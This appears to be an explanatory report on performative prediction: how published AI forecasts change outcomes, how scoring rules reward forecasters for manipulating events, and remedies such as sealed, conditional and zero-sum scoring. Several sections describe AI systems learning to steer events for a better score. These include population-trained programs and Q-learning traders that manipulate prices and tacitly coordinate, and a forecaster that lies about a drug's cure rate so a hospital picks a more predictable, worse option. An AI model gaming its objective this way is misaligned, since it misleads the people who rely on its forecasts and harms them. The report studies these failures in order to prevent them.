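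Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with three stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These models did better in the three easier settings but not in the hardest, where prices were confidently wrong less often and close to 50 percent more often. Newer models might do better, but until someone tests them, a price set mainly by AI agents is a less certain benchmark than the record of markets dominated by people would suggest.

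Comparing AI forecasts with human ones doesn't completely avoid the problem. ForecastBench gave its superforecasters the market price too, and some mentioned it in their explanations. A cleaner comparison would use people who saw neither the price nor any AI forecast, but they would probably be less accurate than people working normally.

### Ways to separate the two, and what they cost

A hospital could measure how well the sepsis model anticipates septic shock by running it silently. The model makes predictions for real patients, but nobody sees the predictions until the outcomes are known. System A would get its expected score of 0.24, and system B 0.40. But nobody would receive a warning, and if warnings cut the risk from 60 to 20 percent, 40 of every 100 high-risk patients would suffer avoidable septic shock. Silent running is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the warnings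 help.

A silent test also can't measure what doctors do with the forecasts. To measure that, the hospital could show the forecasts to a randomly chosen half of its doctors, as in the earlier example. Among high-risk patients, 60 percent would develop septic shock if their doctors did not see the forecasts, and 20 percent if they did. The model's score on patients whose doctors did not see the forecasts measures how well it anticipates septic shock. Its score on the other patients would be worse, and the gap between 60 and 20 percent shows that this is because their doctors used the forecasts to prevent septic shock.

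Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend assigning whole groups of patients, such as all those of one doctor, instead of individual patients. A doctor who sees warnings for some patients may otherwise start treating similar patients differently. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, which makes each one less informative. The number of patients needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

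where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many patients. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Staggered release is easier to accept because everyone eventually gets the forecasts. The hospital introduces the model in one ward at a time, in random order, and compares wards that have it with those still waiting. Suppose better nursing cuts the risk for high-risk patients from 60 to 50 percent everywhere, and the warnings cut it further to 20 percent. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full drop of 40 percentage points to the model, while a comparison with the waiting wards would attribute only 30. The comparison ends once every ward has the model, so it can't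 detect an effect that takes longer to appear. Staff who move between wards may also bring new habits to wards that are still waiting.

A company that sells market forecasts could delay a random selection of them by an hour, as Seeking Alpha could with its articles. But customers who pay for speed would object, and anyone who saw a delayed forecast early could trade on it.

All these methods need a record of who saw each forecast, when they saw it and what they did next. Such records can also help when no experiment is possible. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest tracking how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow the recommendations and the model's accuracy falls, the treatment may be working.

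*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking separately at cases where doctors had no access to the AI's forecast or treated the patient despite a poor one. This leaves less data, and the remaining cases may not be typical. Doctors may ignore a forecast of death because the patient looks stronger than the records suggest. Such patients would survive more often than others with the same forecast, so their results would exaggerate the benefits of treatment.

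Balcarcel and colleagues also favour models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, but these models need either trial data or strong assumptions about why doctors chose each treatment.

### Measuring uncertainty when a model keeps retraining

A forecast's influence on outcomes affects an estimate's margin of error as well as the estimate itself. When a company retrains a model on outcomes that the previous version affected, mistakes in that version carry over into the new data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) splits the error after each round of retraining into new sampling error and the effect of the previous round's error on the data.

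The earlier response function, R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, shows how this works. Suppose a service publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens in 400 cases, and publishes that rate as its next forecast. The forecasts settle around the self-consistent value of 0.5. Each observed rate has a sampling error with a standard deviation of about 0.025. Because 60 percent of the previous error also carries over, the variance of the total error grows towards

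0.025² / (1 − 0.6²)

This gives a standard deviation of about 0.031, a quarter larger than the sampling error alone. A 95 percent confidence interval that ignored the carry-over would contain 0.5 only about 88 percent of the time, or about 61 percent of the time if 90 percent of each error carried over. More rounds of retraining would not correct this, because each round adds new error.

Gao and colleagues found the same kind of problem in simulated data, in a partly simulated study of students, and in a system that learns which language model should answer each question. Their correction requires an estimate of how strongly the model affects the data, which they get by making small changes to the model in use and measuring how the data change. The method needs fresh data in each round and works only if people's responses to the model are mild enough for repeated retraining to converge. Like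 adding noise to a published signal to measure its influence, deliberately changing the model may be unacceptable in medicine or lending.

Even a correct interval around 0.5 would not reveal that the event would have a 0.2 chance if no forecast were published. The service could learn this only by withholding its forecast in some cases.

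## Whether rewarding accuracy teaches a forecaster to influence events

A forecaster that can affect events can improve its score by making them easier to predict. Whether an AI system learns to do this depends largely on whether its training compares the results of publishing different forecasts.

### When the correct forecast scores worst

Take the earlier event with R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, for which the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5. Putting R(p) in place of the true probability in the earlier formula gives an expected Brier score of

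(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p))

The first term is the forecast's error and the second is the uncertainty that remains even for a correct forecast. Substituting 0.2 + 0.6p for R(p) gives

(0.4p − 0.2)² + (0.2 + 0.6p)(0.8 − 0.6p) = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

| Published forecast | Chance of the event | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
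| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Lower scores are better, so the only correct forecast has the worst score. A forecast of 0 is wrong by 20 percentage points even after accounting for its own effect on the event, but it makes the outcome more certain. That lowers the uncertainty term by 0.09 and adds only 0.04 of error.

The logarithmic score, which is closely related to the measure used to train language models, reduces the problem without removing it. It penalises a forecaster without limit for giving a probability of 0 to something that happens, so extreme forecasts no longer score best. For this event, the forecasts that score best are about 0.17 and 0.83, but the true chances are then about 0.30 and 0.70.

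### How general the problem is

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every case. (A proper rule is strictly proper if no other forecast scores as well as the honest one.) For any such rule, and any self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome some chance, some response function makes another forecast score better. This holds even if the outcome always moves less than the forecast does.

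They also showed that such cases are typical. With a smooth scoring rule and a smooth response function drawn at random from a varied enough range, the best-scoring forecast will almost certainly not be self-consistent unless it gives some outcome zero probability.

Suppose an event's chance of happening, given a forecast p, is R(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, so the forecast has only a weak influence. The self-consistent forecast is 0.7, with an expected Brier score of 0.210. A forecast of about 0.77 scores slightly better, at 0.207, although the event's chance is then only 0.71. With the same weak influence, a self-consistent forecast of exactly 0.5 would score best, but a random draw would almost never produce that value.

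Weak influence limits the damage. For a yes-or-no event scored with the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the event's true chance is at most the steepest slope of R times the forecast's distance from one half. In the last example, this limit is 0.2 × 0.27, or about 5 percentage points, which equals the actual gap.

For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the gap as small as we like if we know a limit on the forecast's influence. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Their example is a rule that pays an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response function within the limit.

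In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. Chan constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

Self-consistency doesn't make a forecast harmless either. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would each match the probability of a run once published. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster that published only correct forecasts would therefore have no reason to prefer a 10 percent chance of a run to a 90 percent chance.

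### What training has to compare

A system trained on past data can't improve its training score by influencing events, because they have already happened. Training on outcomes that follow publication creates an opportunity, but whether the system exploits it depends on the method. For the event with R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, three methods lead to different forecasts:

| How developers choose the forecast | Result | Chance of the event once published | Expected Brier score |
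|---|---|---|---|
| Fit it to records from before any forecast existed | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| Retrain repeatedly on outcomes after publication | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Publish different forecasts and keep the one that scores best | 0 or 1 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.20 |

The first two methods treat the outcomes as given and move the forecast towards them. The third also accounts for how the forecast changes the outcomes. Suppose the current forecast is 0.3 and, with that forecast, the event happens 38 percent of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 0.38, which worsens the expected score from 0.242 to 0.247. Trying forecasts near 0.3 would show that lowering the forecast to 0.2 improves the score to 0.232.

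Repeated retraining therefore leads away from manipulation here, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. The forecast that gains the most accuracy from its own influence is usually much harder to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the search generally requires exploring how people respond to many different models, whereas checking that a model is stable requires data from only that model.

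Developers could still make the third comparison without meaning to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways this could happen. A system might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. If customers drop the forecasters with the worst live records, those that make events more predictable will tend to survive, even if their developers trained them all on past data. A system trained only on past events might also keep a general aim of scoring well when it is used in a setting where it knows that people will act on its forecasts.

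### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing the training method could lead a program to exploit its influence. They call an incentive hidden if a program would perform better by using its influence but does not learn to do so.

In the first test, a program predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step and became easy to predict. The program could therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error first.

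With ordinary training, the program passed the test because it did not learn to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often failed the test, even though they were still scored on prediction error. A copy that had made its own future easier to predict had a lower error when the copies were compared, so it was more likely to survive.

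The second test was a game against the program's own previous move. Cooperating lost the program half a point immediately and gained it one point in the next round. Training rewarded only the points from the current round, so the program should never have learned to cooperate. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. A simpler method without a population also produced it in three of five runs. With that method, the program tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and the extra point from the earlier move appeared to come from the current one.

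Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicted which type of article each user would click on. Showing an article at the top increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. These extra changes appeared only in programs that were more than 60 percent accurate, perhaps because less accurate ones could not learn to exploit their influence.

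As a remedy, the researchers moved each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any change it made benefited another program instead. This greatly reduced the problem in the first two tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

These experiments used very small programs in environments built to allow influence. They show that a training method can teach a program to use influence it had left unused, but not how often this happens in real products. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a large language model trained on the outcomes of forecasts that people acted on. Such a test could train two copies of a model on simulated events, one with readers who react to its forecasts and one with readers who ignore them. If the first copy's forecasts became more extreme than the events justified, it would have learned to exploit its influence.

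### AI speculators and trend followers

Trading programs learn from profit rather than forecast accuracy, but they can also gain by influencing what they predict. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which several programs receive information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error how to trade on it. The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation and updates it after every trade.

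A basic version learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised everyone's profits. A version that could also plan ahead learned to manipulate prices. For example, suppose news raises a share's value from $100 to $104. The programs buy until the price reaches $106, investors who follow trends push it to $110, and the programs sell to them before it returns to $104.

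Of the $10 rise, $4 reflects information about the share's value and $6 is a temporary result of the trading. An outside observer would see that the programs bought before the whole rise and might conclude that they had predicted it. The later reversal would help an analyst separate the two amounts.

The programs did this without communicating. Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* why such coordination is difficult. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each program has a reason to abandon the plan. If the price never rises that far, the others can do little to punish a program that broke the plan earlier. The programs overcame this by basing their behaviour on whether the price crossed certain thresholds. They settled on destabilising strategies when trend-following was strong.

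These results all come from simulations. Goldstein says that no data are available on which market participants use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check the pattern in real trading. He argues that the results should carry over well because the programs, unlike people in a laboratory, do not know that they are in an experiment. That is a reason to think the programs' behaviour is realistic, but not that the simulated market is, because the researchers specified how its trend followers behave.

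Results for Q-learning may not apply to language models. *Ex Machina*, a working paper, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund when their returns depended on what others did. Q-learning investors coordinated but tended to withdraw too early. Language models came closer to what economic theory predicts, but differences in their beliefs weakened their coordination.

### Forecasting each possible response

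One proposed remedy is to ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the outcome for each action people might take in response. Boeken and colleagues show that this solves the problem in the earlier Covid-19 example, where no single forecast of an outbreak could be correct. The forecaster says that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers choose distancing, no outbreak follows, and both statements are correct.

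Their theorem shows that, if we know only which variables can affect which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the action separates the forecast from the outcome. Roughly, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor may affect both the action and the outcome. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home, whatever policymakers decide, it also affects the outcome through people's behaviour. The forecaster would then have to include that behaviour among the conditions.

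The conditions also have to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast of how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying which dish they would order. The forecast could still affect their enjoyment by changing which dish they choose. Hudson proves that a decision maker can search a very long list of detailed actions efficiently by repeatedly comparing two halves of the list.

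Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may have reason to give a different one. An example adapted from Othman and Sandholm shows why. Drug A cures 50 percent of patients and drug B cures 25 percent. A hospital uses whichever drug has the higher forecast and scores only the forecast for that drug.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Drug used | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
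| 50% (correct) | 25% (correct) | A | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (correct) | B | 0.19 |

The false forecast leads the hospital to choose the worse drug, whose results are easier to predict. Nobody discovers the error, because no patient receives drug A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out such problems in general, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

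They offer two solutions. The first is to reward the forecaster mainly for good results. Suppose the hospital gives the forecaster one point per cure plus up to 0.2 points for accuracy. A truthful forecaster would average at least 0.5 points per patient, and one that steers the hospital to drug B would average at most 0.45. But the hospital has to know that the cure rates differ by more than 0.2 and be able to state what it values. Stating values is easy if only cures matter, but much harder for a government weighing deaths against closed schools.

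The second solution is to score only the forecast's error and leave out the uncertainty. If n similar cases receive the same forecast, the estimated error is

(observed rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/(n − 1)

The last part corrects for luck in the observed rate. In the opening example, this score averages 0.04 for a forecast of 0 and 0 for a forecast of 0.5, so the forecaster no longer gains by making the event more predictable. But the method needs repeated cases, which a presidential election doesn't provide. It also gives all self-consistent forecasts the same score, so it would not favour the forecast that keeps the bank safe.

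In the drug example, the second solution removes the reward for lying about drug A but doesn't penalize it. A forecaster that gives a false figure for A and a correct one for B scores zero error, the same as an honest forecaster.

### Scoring only unread forecasts

Another proposal, associated with Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, is to make an AI system predict a world that its forecast cannot affect. In one version, developers randomly choose some forecasts to seal before anyone reads them, and train the system only on its scores for those. People can read and use the other forecasts, which earn no score. The system has to produce each forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.

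If the event with R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p has a chance of 0.2 when nobody reads a forecast, the best forecast is 0.2. The system gains nothing by pushing the event towards certainty, because only unread forecasts are scored. This rule rewards anticipation, but the forecasts describe what would happen if nobody acted on them, so they stop being correct once people read them.

Sometimes people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted on it. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for sepsis wants to know the risk without extra treatment. But a city planning for traffic after a concert wants to know how long journeys will take once drivers have seen the forecast.

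Training only on sealed forecasts means that some people must go without a forecast, as happens when a hospital runs a model silently. If a company seals 5 percent of its forecasts, it can train on only 50 of every 1,000. Sealing more would speed up learning but leave more people without warnings.

Sealing a forecast also doesn't completely remove the system's influence on the event, because people may have acted on a forecast it published earlier. A system selected for its scores over many months could therefore benefit from published forecasts that made later sealed events easier to predict, much as the programs in Krueger and colleagues' first test made their own future easier. Sealing all forecasts about a randomly chosen city or company for a long period would reduce this problem, but would also leave that city or company without forecasts for longer.

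### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters for conditional forecasts and score each one relative to the others:

score = own accuracy − average accuracy of the other forecasters

If a forecaster steers the hospital towards the more predictable drug, the others find it easier to predict too, so it gains no advantage.

Suppose the first forecaster says that drug A cures 20 percent of patients and the second correctly says 50 percent. Both correctly say 25 percent for drug B. If the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each drug, it chooses A. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the first loses by 0.09. If the hospital had chosen B, the two would have tied.

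Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by being the only one to change its forecasts, the decision maker chooses the best action and all the forecasters are honest about that action. Under the same general assumptions, only scores that add up to zero across forecasters guarantee this, so developers are unlikely to achieve it by accident.

Zero-sum scores also remove one motive for collusion, because the forecasters can't all gain at once, whereas the simulated speculators could all profit at the expense of trend followers. Forecasters might still collude if they had other reasons to prefer a particular action.

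The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different information, so a disagreement may reflect an honest mistake. If the hospital believes the more favourable forecast, it could then choose a drug that one forecaster had overrated. Hudson also considers averaging the forecasts, but the simplest version of that proof covers only two forecasters.

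Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately trained some networks to account for how their forecasts changed the decision. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained with zero-sum scores became more accurate on both measures and led to better decisions. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that networks had already learned. The experiment supports the remedy but gives no evidence of how often ordinary training causes the problem.

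### Outcomes that nobody sees

A conditional forecast can be checked only if people take the action it assumes. If policymakers impose distancing, nobody learns whether the outbreak would have happened without it. Under Hudson's main method, a forecast for an action that nobody takes does not affect the score, so the forecaster has no reason to lie about it but also little reason to make it accurate.

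Very large errors are somewhat risky for the forecaster who makes them. If one forecaster makes a good action look terrible, another may be able to persuade the decision maker to take it and win by being more accurate, though smaller errors can go uncorrected.

Choosing actions partly at random would provide evidence about all of them. If the hospital gave drug B to a random 1 percent of patients, it could multiply those patients' scores by 100 to make up for their small number. Every forecast would then count equally on average. But only about 100 of 10,000 patients would receive drug B, so the score for forecasts about it would be far less precise than the score for forecasts about drug A.

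No government would abandon disease control at random to test a forecast, and a hospital couldn't knowingly give patients a dangerous drug to test one. Hudson shows that with several forecasters, a decision maker can randomise only among acceptable actions and still make honesty about those actions the forecasters' best strategy. This leaves forecasts about the unacceptable actions untested.

In theory, if the action chosen were always one the forecasters disagreed about, their best strategy would be to forecast honestly for every action. But this relies on honest forecasters agreeing perfectly. If they made even slight errors, they would disagree about every action, and the choice would have nothing to do with which action was best.

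This is a practical example of what Rodemann and colleagues call a fundamental trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. The more consistently people act on a forecast, the less they can learn about what would have happened if they hadn't.

### Warnings meant to change the outcome

Many forecasts are useful because they influence events. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. In both cases, the people using the forecast want to prevent the bad outcome.

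Rewarding accuracy can make a collision-warning system less useful. Suppose drivers brake harder after a stronger warning, so that when the system forecasts a collision with probability p, the actual chance is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. The expected Brier score, for which lower is better, is then 0.8 − 2.2p + 2.2p². It is lowest at p = 0.5, where the chance of a collision is 50%, although a forecast of p = 1 would reduce that chance to 20%.

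| Warning | Chance of a collision | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

With the most accurate warning, a collision happens half the time. The strongest warning reduces the chance to 20 percent but scores as badly as no warning. The correct forecast does score best here, so the problem is that accuracy is the wrong goal.

Rewarding the system only for preventing collisions could also backfire, because it could warn drivers constantly until they stopped paying attention. Fybish and Susnjak describe researchers as divided over a similar choice. Some want to use the influence of predictions for good ends, but this may let developers' values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility. Others want to reduce that influence, which may mean losing its benefits.

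A conditional warning avoids part of this conflict. If the chance of a collision is 80 percent without braking and 20 percent with hard braking, a system that reports both figures gives the driver a strong reason to brake without exaggerating the danger. Its developers can check the 20 percent figure against cases where drivers braked hard. To check the 80 percent figure, they need either cases where drivers ignored the warning, though those drivers may differ from others, or tests on a closed track where nobody gets hurt.
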